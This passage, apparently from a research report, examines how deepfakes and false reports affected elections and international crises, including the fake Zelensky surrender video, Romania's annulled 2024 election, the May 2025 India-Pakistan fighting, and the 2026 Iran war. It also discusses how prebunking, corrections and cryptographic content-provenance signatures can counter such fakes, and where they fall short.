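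Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues (2024), in *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, found that slow counts lower voters' confidence and that explaining the delay in advance protects against this. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports a lasting increase in those beliefs. An election office that expects a slow count could therefore tell voters a week beforehand, at almost no cost.

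Carey and colleagues note that CISA, the American source of these messages, no longer helps states respond to election misinformation. Local officials can repeat the same facts, but each would have to write and distribute the material, and voters in other states may never have heard of those officials.

### Fakes in an international crisis

Researchers have done much less to test whether a fake makes people want to retaliate against another country. The most alarming evidence comes from an exercise described in Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*. NATO military planners received accurate reports along with one fabricated news video, and ordered military action against a fictional region, Valkenvania, based on the video.

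The account comes from the company that made the fake and sells tools to detect them. It doesn't mention a comparison group that received the same false news in writing, so the planners might have attacked after reading it too. Officers in an exercise know that nobody will die, and may assume that the organisers want them to act on any report they receive. The exercise is a good reason to run a proper trial with several groups, including one whose members must confirm a report through a second source before giving an order.

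In *Let's Get Reel*, a preprint from September 2026, people who watched an AI-made video about an international situation changed their foreign-policy preferences no more than people who read a long text about it, and slightly less than people who read a text with pictures. The researchers were comparing ways to present a scenario and were not trying to deceive anyone, so a person who mistakes an AI-made video for real footage of an attack on her country may react quite differently.

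False statements by governments can affect the public's wish to punish an aggressor. Morse and Pratt report that, in their other research, they found that foreign governments' messages can significantly reduce Americans' willingness to punish them for breaking international law, and that international organisations are effective at countering these governments' denials. Neutral observers are a reasonable choice to determine who fired first, because each side's citizens have reason to distrust the other side's government.

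### Five cases compared

The five cases differ in what was false and in who could credibly say so.

| Case | What was false | Who answered, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, March 2022 | Video of President Zelensky telling soldiers to surrender | Officials two weeks in advance, then Zelensky the same day |
| Romania, late 2024 | Apparent grassroots support on TikTok | Intelligence services ten days after the vote, then a court |
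| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Invasion reports, old footage, a few deepfakes | Government accounts, journalists and volunteers, over hours or days |
| Iran war, 2026 | Footage of strikes on Israel and American forces | Journalists and volunteers on social media, often late |
| US midterms, November 2026 | Allegations against candidates, rumours of cheating | Researchers, local officials and one affected candidate |

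On 2 March 2022, a Ukrainian government centre warned that Russia might release a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. Two weeks later, hackers put one on the website of a Ukrainian television channel. Zelensky quickly posted a video of himself dismissing it, and the big social media platforms removed the fake. There were no reports of soldiers laying down their arms because of it.

The warning is often credited with the fake's failure, and it probably helped. The fake was also crude, and its head did not match its body. Zelensky had been posting videos from Kyiv almost daily, so soldiers could compare the fake with a familiar face and voice. They would also have expected such an order to come through their commanders. An official nobody recognises, in a country without an internet connection, would have had a much harder time discrediting a fake.

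Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 4 December the government released intelligence documents describing coordinated TikTok accounts, paid influencers and campaign money he had not declared. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the result, which it had just confirmed.

The court's ruling mentioned the use of AI in the campaign, but the published evidence mainly concerned hidden coordination and funding. TikTok uses a form of AI to choose which videos to recommend, but the documents did not show that deepfakes won Georgescu the vote, or how many votes the campaign changed. Some headlines went further than this evidence by calling it the first election that AI had overturned.

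Romania's problem was public trust in the institutions behind the annulment of its election. The public could not inspect most of the intelligence, and the investigative site Snoop later reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the online campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that a court should not annul an election solely on the basis of classified intelligence. Romania held the election again in May 2025, without Georgescu, and the centrist Nicușor Dan won. The annulment had set a precedent for losing candidates, and Dan's opponent asked the court to annul the new result too. The court refused.

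During four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, false claims of invasion spread so fast that government agencies began publishing fact-checks on X. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Indian television channels repeated online claims and reported that Indian forces had entered Pakistan. AI chatbots sometimes described invented events to people trying to check the news. One deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister quoted a fake British newspaper front page in the Senate to praise his country's air force.

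The false television reports may have mattered more than the deepfakes, because viewers expected broadcasters to have checked them. Government fact-checkers were poor substitutes, since they had much more reason to correct claims that embarrassed their own side than claims that flattered it. India also did not acknowledge until 31 May that it had lost fighter jets, and anyone who had dismissed all such reports as Pakistani propaganda then learned that some were true. The falsehoods did not prevent India and Pakistan from agreeing to a ceasefire on 10 May, though they may have made it harder for the two governments to defend the ceasefire to their own publics.

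When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, social media filled with footage of explosions in Tel Aviv and of a sinking American aircraft carrier. Some of it came from older wars and video games, and some was made with AI. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that is hawkish on Iran, cites a New York Times count of more than 110 different pro-Iranian deepfakes in two weeks.

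Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* counted how many Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write on X, mentioned AI. Their share of all notes rose from 1.5% at the time of the 2024 US election to between 7% and 8% in early 2026. X shows a note to the public only if volunteers with different viewpoints rate it helpful, and the share of notes that passed this test had fallen.

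The count is a rough guide to the number of fakes. Its search terms included "bot" and "gemini", so it would have picked up notes that accused someone of running automated accounts. It would also have included notes that wrongly called a real video AI-made. X's own chatbot, Grok, produced this kind of error when it labelled videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes, which fuelled rumours about where he was. Some amateur investigators also used detection software to reject authentic images. People who consult such tools because they distrust governments can therefore be misled by the tools as well.

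Before election day in the US midterms, a university researcher pointed out that the videos about Sherrod Brown and James Talarico resembled earlier Russian ones. In Westchester County, a Republican congressman rejected the rumours about broken ballot scanners. He was speaking against his party's interest, which made him the kind of source that Carey and colleagues tested. Few officials can count on such help, and it is too early to say how many voters the researcher or the congressman persuaded.

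### How many harmful election fakes were there?

In a British survey, *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 87.4% of respondents were concerned that deepfakes would affect election results, and 92.1% were concerned that deepfakes would increase distrust in information.

Counts from 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries that held elections, found much less than that. The Alan Turing Institute identified 27 AI-made items that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world. In half of them nobody meant to deceive, as when a candidate used AI to translate a speech, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without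 AI. *Beyond Credibility* notes that deepfakes dominate the debate, although simpler visual fakes are more common.

These counts are good evidence that deepfakes did not swamp the elections of 2024, but weaker evidence that fakes did no harm. Researchers can count public posts more easily than private messages or phone calls. Meta was also reporting on its own platforms and had an interest in a low number. A count gives the same weight to a silly picture of a candidate and a forged recording released two days before a close vote, although one well-timed fake could matter more than a hundred others. AI-related notes on X have also increased since then, so the next elections may not resemble those of 2024.

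### What the cases cannot show

Any account of what a fake or a correction achieved in a real case relies on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The experiments on election messages had a control group, which read about cooking sauces, but nobody can observe March 2022 without the Ukrainian warning or the Romanian campaign without the TikTok accounts.

Comparing corrected fakes with uncorrected ones would give a misleading picture of whether corrections work, because officials answer the fakes that are already spreading and ignore those that nobody has noticed. In a hypothetical campaign with 100 fakes, officials might correct only the ten that have reached a million people. Even if each correction halved a fake's later spread, those ten would end up with far larger audiences than the other 90, and a careless analyst would wrongly conclude that corrections make fakes more popular.

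Successful prevention is even harder to see. In February 2022 American officials said that Russia planned to stage a video of a Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors, as a pretext for invasion. No such video appeared in the form they described. The announcement may have persuaded Russia to drop the plan, or the intelligence may have been wrong. Reporters asked the State Department for proof, and one reminded it of its past claims about Iraqi weapons. The department refused to release its evidence, to protect its sources. Journalists and researchers therefore write mostly about fakes that reached many people, which may make institutions look worse at stopping fakes than they are.

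### Proving what an institution really published

Content provenance standards are meant to let people check whether a supposed source published something, which is a faster way to answer some fakes. The best known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft.

An election office that uses such a standard runs a program that computes a short code, called a hash, from its video. Changing anything in the file changes the hash. The office then signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only it holds, and attaches the signature to the video. Anyone's phone or browser can use the matching public key to confirm that the office signed this exact file. A forger without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, however realistic the fake video is.

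Cryptographic signatures would help most when attackers impersonate a trusted source. The fake Zelensky video appeared on a real channel's website. In December 2023, a hacking group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over streaming services in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada and broadcast a newscast with an AI-generated presenter, as The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* recounts. If viewers' devices had checked for the broadcaster's signature, the hackers would have needed its private key as well as access to its channel.

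A missing signature is strong evidence that a video is fake only if nearly all genuine videos have one. Suppose half of all videos presented as coming from an army are fake, and none of the fakes has a valid signature. If viewers can see a signature on 99% of the genuine videos, an unsigned video has a 99% chance of being fake. If they can see one on only 60%, the chance falls to 71%, which is too uncertain to act on in a crisis. People can easily strip the signature by taking a screenshot, and platforms may remove it when they process an upload. Brookings points out that X's penalty for undisclosed AI war footage depends partly on data of this kind, which users can delete.

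A valid signature shows who published a video and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true. NTV could have validly signed its deepfake of the Ukrainian official. Governments also cannot sign footage that other people film. The most important recordings in a scandal or a war often come from witnesses or employees who have good reasons to stay anonymous. If the public came to regard every unsigned video as fake, a minister filmed taking a bribe could dismiss the real footage because it was unsigned.
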